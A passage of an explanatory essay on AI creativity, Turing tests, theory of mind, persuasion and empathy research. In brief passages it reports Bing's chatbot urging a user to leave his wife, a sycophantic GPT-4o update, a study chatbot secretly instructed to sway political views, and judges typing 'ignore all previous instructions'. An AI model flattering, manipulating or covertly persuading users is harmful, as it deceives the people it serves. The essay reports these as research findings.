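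Real training never exactly reaches this ideal solution, and other training stages have different effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on worked examples doesn't necessarily cause collapse and, depending on the model and the data, can even make the answers more varied than the examples. Training on preferences is the stage that research has repeatedly linked to reduced variety.

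### Do raters really favour the familiar?

The example assumed that they do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for evidence in HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. To measure how typical each answer was, they used a base model to calculate how probable its words were. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The result held with two different base models and is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

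The researchers write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y)

Putting this into the formula for the trained model gives probabilities proportional to

p(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, their probabilities after training are proportional to p(y) raised to a power γ above one, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. If γ is 3, the three coffee jokes go from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 78, 17 and 5, even if no rater dislikes the third joke.

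This explains how collapse could happen even if a company measured its raters' preferences perfectly. But a preference for typical answers may not always be a bias. Of two equally correct answers, the more typical one may also be clearer and better organised, which is a good reason to prefer it. HelpSteer's ratings are also about helpfulness in general, and people may care much more about surprise when choosing between two poems than between two explanations of a tax form.

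### Asking for several answers at once

The same researchers propose a remedy that anyone can use, which is to ask a chatbot for several responses at once, each with its probability. When they asked five separate times for a joke about coffee, the chatbot gave the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". When they asked for five jokes using their method, the replies included one about a latte going to therapy because it had too much foam to deal with, and another describing cold brew as "coffee that took a gap year to find itself".

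Verbalized sampling asks a model for a range of answers with probabilities instead of just one answer. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that this increases variety because every prompt has its own most likely reply. A request for one joke is most likely to produce the most familiar joke, while a request for a range of jokes with probabilities is most likely to produce a varied list, because such lists are varied in the text the model learned from. The paper reports that, in creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, raised human ratings by 25.7 per cent and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

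The percentages that a model writes beside its jokes don't necessarily match how often it would tell them, and they may not be what makes the method work. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for every possible answer, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities when asked plainly and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 per cent. When the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt, where developers set a chatbot's general behaviour, verbalized sampling did slightly better for both models. Asking for a long list will probably work nearly as well as verbalized sampling.

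Either way, the rare jokes were still in the model after post-training. Schaeffer and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their metaphors, since the sculptors and pickpockets had turned up without any special request. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, contrary to the claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that developers would have to change how they train the models.

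Developers can do that too. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes one that keeps good but rare answers in the training data and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Such a reward would directly counteract the preference for the familiar, but its size is hard to set because the dictionary program with no ideas is also novel and surprising.

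### Why an automatic mark helps proofs more than jokes

The reward formula has quite a different effect when a computer can mark the answer. Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the original model is right one time in ten. With β at 0.2, the probability of each correct proof is multiplied by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, before rescaling, and the model's success rate rises from 10 to 94 per cent. Unusual proofs aren't penalised, because the checker gives every correct proof the same mark. If one valid method was three times as common as another before training, it is still three times as common afterwards.

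In practice, variety shrinks in mathematics and programming too, because a model learns only from the attempts it makes and the most common approach gets the most practice. But in these fields the loss shows up in the results. *PRISM* (2026) explains that once a model's attempts are all variants of the same solution, the reward provides no new information and progress stalls. For example, if a model makes a thousand attempts at a hard problem using the same wrong approach, they all score zero. Developers therefore have a measurable reason to keep the attempts varied, and they can tell at once whether a fix has worked. *PRISM* proposes training the model to reach different kinds of correct answer on demand.

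Judging taste takes far more work than checking a proof, which a program can do in one run. If people prefer one joke to another 55 per cent of the time, a developer would need nearly 400 comparisons for the 95 per cent confidence interval to exclude an even split. Using a model as the judge takes less work, but it can reward the wrong things, as Gemini's marks for oogiri answers showed.

Averaging ratings is also a problem because it favours jokes that everyone mildly likes over jokes that some people love and others dislike. If half the raters give a joke 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 2, its average is 5.5, so a model trained on the average learns to tell a joke that everyone rates 6 instead.

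Models have improved much faster on work that can be checked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the creativity tests, over a period that partly overlaps with METR's, scores hardly moved and answers became more alike.

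These two trends measure different kinds of things. Task length has no upper limit, while scores on the word test stop at about 100. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so a lack of automatic scoring slows progress but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

### What early samples miss

A chatbot's first few answers can hide much of what the model could write. In the coffee example, the third joke appears in 20 per cent of the original model's answers and 5 per cent of the trained model's. Someone who asked each model ten times would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing the joke at least once from the original, but only a 39 per cent chance from the trained model. They would be wrong to conclude that the trained model can't produce the joke, and asking it for a list of jokes might show this. Similarly, fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's books brought out prose that its default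 style had hidden.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with older models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no post-training of this kind when they first amazed people, so they drew on a wider range of continuations, including some very odd ones. Occasionally one of these is wonderful, and readers naturally assume the model intended it. But one surprise doesn't show that the model could write another when asked, or keep the rest of the poem consistent with it.

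A better test of control is to request something specific and unusual, such as ten metaphors for time that don't involve water, travel or craft, and count how many follow the instruction and still make sense. A model that produces wild metaphors by accident will often fail this test, while one that compares time to a river when given no constraints may pass easily.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have more control over how varied their answers are, though their default answers have stayed narrow. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for varied answers helped more capable models more, which suggests that they can move away from their usual answers when prompted. Comparing a startling fragment from 2020 with a bland reply from 2026, each from a one-line prompt, shows how the models' default answers differ but little about what either could write on request. Such a comparison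 could easily mislead someone into thinking that AI had lost its imagination.

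## Have social skills advanced as early conversations suggested?

Long before language models existed, people overrated computers after talking to them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords from what a person typed and turned the sentence into a question. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that some people treated ELIZA as a serious attempt at imitating a human, although Weizenbaum objected.

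In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. His main evidence was a transcript in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. Lemoine had assembled the transcript from several sessions, and one of his questions assumed that LaMDA would like more people to know it was sentient. A model trained to continue text plausibly would probably answer yes to such a question whether or not it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him.

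In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited conversations to five exchanges. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 soon impressed people in shorter, calmer conversations.

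Conversations like these led people to expect that machines would soon pass for human, understand what others think, and persuade and comfort them. Researchers have since tested all four abilities.

### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. In the usual three-party version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Each tries to convince the judge that it is the human, and the judge then chooses one. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chooses the machine, so a machine that judges can't tell from a person should win about half.

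Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* points out that this was a forecast about future machines, not the criterion for passing, although people sometimes treat it as a pass mark of 30 per cent.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used a format that is easier for the machine, in which each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent. GPT-4o later reached 77 per cent in another two-party test. But a judge who thinks everyone sounds human will accept every machine in this format. A three-party test prevents this because the judge talks to both a person and a machine, can compare them directly, and has to reject one.

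Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with students at UC San Diego and with people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Every language model received a prompt telling it to convince the judge that it was human, along with background information such as recent news. Some also received a persona, which was a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 15-minute games. The win rates were:

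| | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat its human rivals in almost three out of four games. Without it, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games, and GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s. GPT-4o scored 77 per cent in the two-party format and 21 per cent overall in this one, but the difference is not a sign of decline, because the later test removed the persona as well as adding a human rival.

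Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models. They then ran new games with it, so the high win rates weren't just the luckiest results from those trials. However, an ordinary user wouldn't have had that prompt.

The judges' questions help to explain the results. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about things like feelings, opinions and humour in 50 per cent, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models have read many descriptions of such experiences. Judges did better when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

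GPT-5's win rate in the longer games was lower than GPT-4.5's in the shorter ones, but we can't infer that GPT-5 was worse at imitating people. Llama's win rate also fell, from 65 to 56 per cent among Prolific users, even though the model hadn't changed, but that could be due to chance. Longer games or more experienced judges may have made the test harder. Both models still passed after a median of 44 messages per game, so their success didn't depend on a five-minute limit.

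Passing also seemed to depend on a human telling the model whom to imitate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models might be able to appear human but be less able to work out how. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland in May 2026 by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt. They expected the model to fail because its training data contains much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

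ChatGPT passed, with judges right in 17 of 36 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and too uncertain to count either way in 3. Judges often looked for slang and mistakes, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. One judge chose a reply partly because it was missing a comma. The experiment was small, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is consistent with judges being right about two-thirds of the time, so it is much weaker evidence than Jones and Bergen's that people can't tell the difference.

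Even when people can't tell a model's writing from a person's, differences may remain. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. They scored the judges on a standard measure of how well they could tell the two apart, where zero means guessing. People scored 1.36 at picking out GPT-4's answers but only 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's, while GPT-5 scored 2.09 at picking out GPT-5's answers. A simple statistical program that used features such as punctuation and typing errors was right about 92 per cent of the time. GPT-5's writing had become more human, but it still contained clues that people missed.

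### Understanding what someone else believes

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The classic test is a false-belief task. In one example, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, and the test-taker has to say what she thinks is in the bag.

The reader has to set aside the knowledge that the bag contains popcorn. The woman knows only what the label says, so the right answer is that she expects chocolate. A child who answers "popcorn" is reporting what is in the bag instead of what the woman believes. Most children learn to answer correctly at about four or five.

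Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave 20 variations of this kind of task to early GPT models, which did badly. *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023) reports that when Kosinski tried again in January 2023, GPT-3.5 got 85 per cent right, and that GPT-4 soon reached nearly 90, about the level of a seven-year-old. Kosinski concluded that the models had spontaneously acquired something resembling theory of mind. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied that the models might have memorised the answers from articles about these tests, though Kosinski had written new versions to prevent this.

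*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different check by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who made small changes to the task that removed the false belief. For example, if the bag is transparent, the woman can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task but failed the changed one. A program that always repeated the word on the label would do the same, so success on the original task alone couldn't show that GPT-3.5 was keeping track of what the woman could see.

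Kosinski's later work used 40 specially written tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But hardly anyone had checked whether adults would also make mistakes on the same tests.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a set of tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and 1,907 people. Almost all the people and models passed the ordinary false-belief tasks. The GPT models again did badly on changes like Ullman's, but 757 people who tried those changes also failed half of them. Failing a question about a transparent container therefore doesn't prove that someone lacks theory of mind. People and models may both have followed the familiar story too closely, or failed to think about what transparency means.

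GPT-4 matched or beat people on hints, irony and stories about deception, but did worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear, when the expected answer was no.

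Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every question of this kind right. On the original questions, it had avoided committing to an answer, perhaps because of post-training. Llama 2, by contrast, beat people on those questions, but further tests suggested that it simply tended to answer that characters didn't know things. This looked like insight because the right answer was always no.

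Newer models are less easily misled by changes to theory of mind tasks. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new changes based on Ullman's principles, because recent models might have seen the originals in training. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 handled such changes better than other models did. The researchers think reasoning models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, but doubt that they have a new way of reasoning about minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes leading models' performance as brittle, even though they match people on many standard tests.

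In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked at how two fairly small models pass such a task and found components that track whether a representation still matches reality. The same components responded to false beliefs and to outdated photographs, such as a photo of a full biscuit tin after somebody has eaten the biscuits. This suggests the components aren't specific to reasoning about minds, though the experiment didn't rule out that the models also have components specific to beliefs. Using a general method to understand people isn't necessarily a defect, as long as it works in new situations.

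Models do less well when they have to cause a belief than when they only have to predict one. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes tests in which models had to give someone a particular belief by planning and taking actions instead of just talking. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief had to be false as when it had to be true. If it succeeded at 90 per cent of the true-belief tasks, for example, it would succeed at only 60 per cent of the false-belief ones. People also found the false-belief tasks harder.

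### Changing people's minds

Researchers had less reason to expect large advances in persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review from December 2024, found no evidence that models were much more persuasive than human experts, but such evidence existed eighteen months later.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal. They weren't told which it was, and afterwards they rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

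The human persuaders were much stronger than the paid amateurs in earlier experiments. They included the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. The best could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion | AI's additional change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
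| Best in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their average rose by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them.

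The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at a similar speed and length to the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of less than two points either way.

The AI's extra words mattered because they contained more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers restricted it. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which partners had told them more falsehoods. Much of the AI's advantage over the best humans therefore came from producing arguments quickly, which isn't what most people mean by social skill. At human speed, it was still as persuasive as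 a champion debater. But nobody can say 294 words in a second, so the AI might lose its lead in a spoken conversation.

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. On average, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser than after an unrelated chat, and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

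These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among people who answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

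A company that wanted to influence its users would have to do so during ordinary use, when most people aren't discussing politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

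The covert version moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary between people), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

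Part of the reason is that many people never encountered the argument. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was about

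0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the average effect, but only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of two, and something else must explain the other factor of five. A passing remark is a weaker argument than a whole conversation, and the covert version typically devoted 54 words to basic income when it came up, compared with 212 in the open one.

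Timing probably mattered too, because people gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. The covert effect was about 0.10 among people whose chatbot had a chance to mention basic income in the previous day, and 0.06 among those whose chatbot had a chance in the previous week. These people weren't randomly selected, but the pattern fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

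The covert chatbot was also less subtle than its designers hoped, as users rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, or have it argue more forcefully, though users would notice forceful arguments more easily. The experiment covered only one issue, chosen because few Americans have firm views on it. Opinions on abortion or immigration would probably be harder to change.

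### Comforting people

Early examples of AI sympathy, such as GPT-4's reply to the message about a sick relative, have proved representative of single AI replies. In a study by John Ayers and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in April 2023, health professionals rated answers by doctors and by ChatGPT to 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum, without knowing which was which. They called 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, but fewer than 5 per cent of the doctors'. Blind ratings are important here because people may rate a kind message lower if they know a machine wrote it.

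However, the doctors were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time. Their answers averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211, and a short answer can easily seem curt. Also, the people who judged the empathy weren't the patients who had asked the questions.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments avoid this last problem because the people in the conversations did the rating. People who talked to the AI about Save the Children rated it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than others rated their canvasser. In the policy conversations, when the AI was limited to short, slow messages, people's ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7 points out of 100, although the AI seemed more human. Feeling understood therefore depended partly on getting a long, prompt reply, which a machine can provide at any hour. These conversations were about policies and donations,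 so the findings may not apply to conversations about a bereavement.

Evidence about longer use is less encouraging. In a four-week trial published in March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT. People who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to spend on it, so heavy use may have made some people lonelier, or lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

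People don't necessarily come to dislike a chatbot as they use it more. During the first month of Velez and colleagues' experiment, people's average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, and their rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. However, they were paid to use it for tasks such as planning trips, so these results are weak evidence about whether it would make a good confidant. Nobody has shown that the large advantage in blind ratings of single replies carries over to people who rely on a chatbot for months.

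### Why one good exchange doesn't predict a relationship

A single reply can succeed by being warm and agreeable, but a friend who always agrees is little help to someone about to make a bad decision. Suppose a person complains about their sister every week for a year. A sympathetic reply that takes their side might get the best rating each time. A good friend would at some point suggest ringing the sister, and might get a worse rating that day. Adding up the 52 ratings would therefore favour the adviser who always took the person's side over the one who was the better friend.

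In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Training on ratings of individual replies can thus improve the early examples people see while making their longer relationship with the model worse.

A relationship also gives a model many more chances to go wrong. A person who asks for one comforting message will probably never see the behaviour Roose saw after two hours. A close relationship also draws on a shared history. People in the Turing tests and persuasion experiments were talking to strangers, so a model didn't have to remember last month's quarrel or notice that somebody was unusually quiet. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI that beats a stranger might not beat someone the listener already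 knows and trusts.

Group conversation requires other skills. A group of five has ten relationships to keep track of, compared with one between two people, and a joke that pleases one member may embarrass another. Someone in a group also has to decide when to speak, and a chatbot that replies well when addressed could still do this badly enough to be unpleasant company. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders had to take strict turns, and Jones and Bergen's players could send only one message at a time, so neither experiment measured this ability.

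*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes one of the few tests of models in a group. Seventeen people and 19 language models held timed discussions in mixed groups and tried to work out who was human. People sometimes mistook models for humans, but some signs still gave the humans away. The experiment was too small to show how much harder a group is than a private chat, and a model can sound human in a group without being good company. Models also have difficulty passing as human in speech. In the tests reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly judged whether a spoken conversation involved a machine about 73 per cent of the time.

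### Which early signs held up

The early conversations were a good guide to how people would respond to machines, but a less reliable guide to what the machines could do. ELIZA showed in the 1960s that people would confide in a program, and later models gave them far better reasons to. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a scientific review from October 2023, said that ChatGPT and LaMDA "appear to have either passed or sidestepped the Turing test". But GPT-4o, a later model, lost about four in five Turing test games when it had no persona. Other models did pass once researchers gave them a character to play.

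Kosinski's claim had a similar history. Ullman's transparent-bag test showed that it was premature for GPT-3.5, but newer models are much harder to trick. The assessment changed again when Strachan and colleagues gave the trick questions to people, which made the models' mistakes look less serious.

Contests with champion debaters showed that AI was better at persuasion than anyone had reason to think in 2024, but eight weeks of ordinary use showed that this ability had little effect on people who hadn't chosen to have the argument. The early signs of empathy have held up for single replies, but tests that could change that conclusion would have to last for months and measure whether people's lives had improved.

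## Why do people disagree about the same joke, poem or story?

Tests of humour, writing and sympathy depend on people's judgements, and people can judge the same text in opposite ways. Critics were divided over a short story that Sam Altman posted on X on 11 March 2025. An unreleased OpenAI model had written it from the prompt "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. Altman wrote that this was the first time AI writing had "really struck" him, and that the model had got "the vibe of metafiction so right".

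The story's narrator is a chatbot. A woman called Mila, who has lost someone called Kai, asks it to imitate him, and then visits less and less often. The narrator repeatedly interrupts the story to admit that it invented them both to satisfy a prompt, and it compares grief with its own loss of memories when engineers retrain it. Altman didn't say how many stories the model had written before this one, so readers couldn't know whether this story was typical.

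### What were the critics judging?

The Guardian printed the story the next day with a response by the novelist Jeanette Winterson, according to *Literature Is Not a Vibe* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The Week quotes Winterson calling the story "beautiful and moving" and admiring its "understanding of its lack of understanding". Zvi's *They Took MY Job?* collects many other reactions. The writer Patrick McKenzie picked out the line "They don't tell you what they take", about engineers removing some of the narrator's memories, and thought great authors would have been glad to write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also writes fiction, called the story "obvious slop". When somebody challenged him to do better, he wrote his own story from the same prompt, but Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee in charge of the creative writing project, preferred the model's.

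In Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, the novelist Lincoln Michel read the story as a teacher would read a student's. Michel thought the premise was fine and liked the passage that contains McKenzie's favourite line, but found that the idea never develops, Mila has no character, and the metaphors clash. One passage describes the story as held together with nails, then as cut from cloth, and calls the prompt a spell. Michel concluded that a decent literary magazine would reject the story.

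McKenzie and Michel therefore agreed about one of the best passages, but disagreed about how much a good passage is worth. Michel complained that nearly all the praise was for single lines, and compared this to calling a broken watch great because one of its parts has a nice shape. Knowledge of other books also made a difference. Roon singled out the narrator's description of itself as "a democracy of ghosts", and would have followed any stranger who wrote that. Michel pointed out that Vladimir Nabokov had used the same phrase in the novel *Pnin*.

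Other critics judged something besides the text. The Express Tribune reported that the novelist Tracy Chevalier mocked the prompt, which she thought was bound to produce "self-referential navel gazing". TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff looked ahead to publishers generating thousand-page epics. Gizmodo's Kyle Barr called the story "trash", and "doubly trash" because an AI wrote it. Santiago Cortes's review in ArtReview focused on Altman's wish to be liked. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025) argued that people shouldn't judge the story as if a literary magazine had published it.

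Many of these verdicts are compatible. A story can have a clever idea, as the comedian David Baddiel said this one did, and be a large improvement on earlier AI fiction, yet still be too flat to publish. Michel, one of its harshest readers, admitted that he wouldn't necessarily have recognised it as AI writing and that it was much less robotic than the AI-written student essays he had seen. People who disagreed about whether the story was good may have disagreed much less about whether AI was improving.

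### How far do tastes differ?

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone judged the same quality, because people find different things funny or moving. Any measure of this disagreement has to allow for people agreeing by chance. If two people each pick one joke in ten at random to call funny, and call the rest unfunny, they will still agree on about 82 per cent of the jokes.

A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares Dₒ, how often raters actually disagree, with Dₑ, how often they would disagree if chance had distributed the same ratings:

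α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two people who agree about 82 per cent of jokes have an alpha of about 0.

In *HumorGen*, a paper on their small joke-writing model, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had three people choose the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs, without knowing which model had written which joke. All three agreed on 19 pairs, or 31.7 per cent. But three people choosing by coin toss would agree on 25 per cent of pairs on average, and on 19 or more pairs in about 15 per cent of such experiments.

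To estimate alpha, consider the raters two at a time. When all three agree, no two of them disagree. When they split two against one, two of the three possible pairings disagree. Dₒ is therefore 0.683 × 2/3, or 0.456. Random choices would give a Dₑ of about 0.5, so

α ≈ 1 − 0.456 / 0.5 ≈ 0.09

Ajayi and Mitra report a much higher alpha of 0.412, which they calculated with their model judge as an extra rater. That doesn't fit their other figures. The judge matched individual people's votes only 52.4 per cent of the time, so including it should have lowered alpha slightly.

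The three raters were master's students in computer science or AI, and Ajayi and Mitra chose them from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with one another in a trial. A random group might have agreed even less. But many of the pairs were two fairly good jokes, and people would presumably agree more when comparing a good joke with a terrible one. People can also agree more about longer work, as the experts who applied 14 tests to short stories did.

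Low agreement between individuals doesn't make it impossible to find out which joke more people prefer. If single raters have an agreement of α, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of k raters:

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.09, one person's reaction to a joke is a poor guide to the next person's. Averaging three people's ratings gives a reliability of only 0.23, but averaging a hundred gives 0.91, so the average of a hundred reactions is a good guide to the average of another hundred.

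### Do experts and ordinary readers want different things?

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) tested people with no particular expertise in poetry. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. The researchers used the first poems ChatGPT produced, without choosing the best. Readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they tended to take the AI poems for human ones. In another experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

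Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. Someone who reads little poetry may reasonably enjoy a clear poem more than an obscure one. But the result shows that ChatGPT wrote better poems than Emily Dickinson only if poems should be judged by their immediate appeal to people who seldom read poetry.

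*Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2025) reports the opposite preference among experts. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, spent three and a half months writing "The Sifter", which began with a line from a television version of *The Leopard* about searching through ashes. Given the same line, GPT-5 wrote a poem of the same length in well under a minute. Two poets, one very senior and one a prize-winning youth laureate, compared the poems without knowing which was which. Both preferred Holyoak's and correctly identified GPT-5's. The younger poet found GPT-5's "pretty unoriginal and bland", and the senior one called it "a closed system of platitudes".

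This is only one pair of poems and two judges, who would both have identified the AI poem a quarter of the time by guessing. Holyoak chose the judges and had written one of the poems. He asked them which poem was by an AI and what they thought of each, so their suspicions may have affected their opinions. GPT-5 had one attempt from a short prompt, with no revision, while Holyoak had a summer to write his poem. He and Porter also used different poems and models, so the difference between their results may not be entirely due to expertise.

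Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because trained writers and general readers compared the same kinds of passages under the same conditions. General readers were 30 percentage points more likely than the writers to choose the prompted models' passages as better written. With the fine-tuned model, the gap shrank to 12 points. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about the usual chatbot style, which bothered the writers far more than it did the general readers.

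Expertise may not fully explain the writers' preferences, because they were judging one another's work and may have recognised and liked a style that their creative writing programmes teach. A forecaster should decide whose opinion matters before looking at samples. General readers are the right judges for a forecast of what will sell, and experts for a forecast of what other writers will admire.

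### What does the author's name change?

Researchers can measure the effect of a label by showing people the same work and changing only the stated author. Porter and Machery told one group of readers that a person had written every poem, told another group that an AI had, and told a third group nothing about authorship. Readers who believed an AI had written the poems rated them lower, regardless of who had actually written them.

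People's judgments of pictures also depend on who they think made them. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings, each labelled as the work of a person or an AI. People liked the paintings with a human label more and rated them higher for beauty, depth and monetary worth. The labels were assigned at random, so the paintings themselves can't explain the difference.

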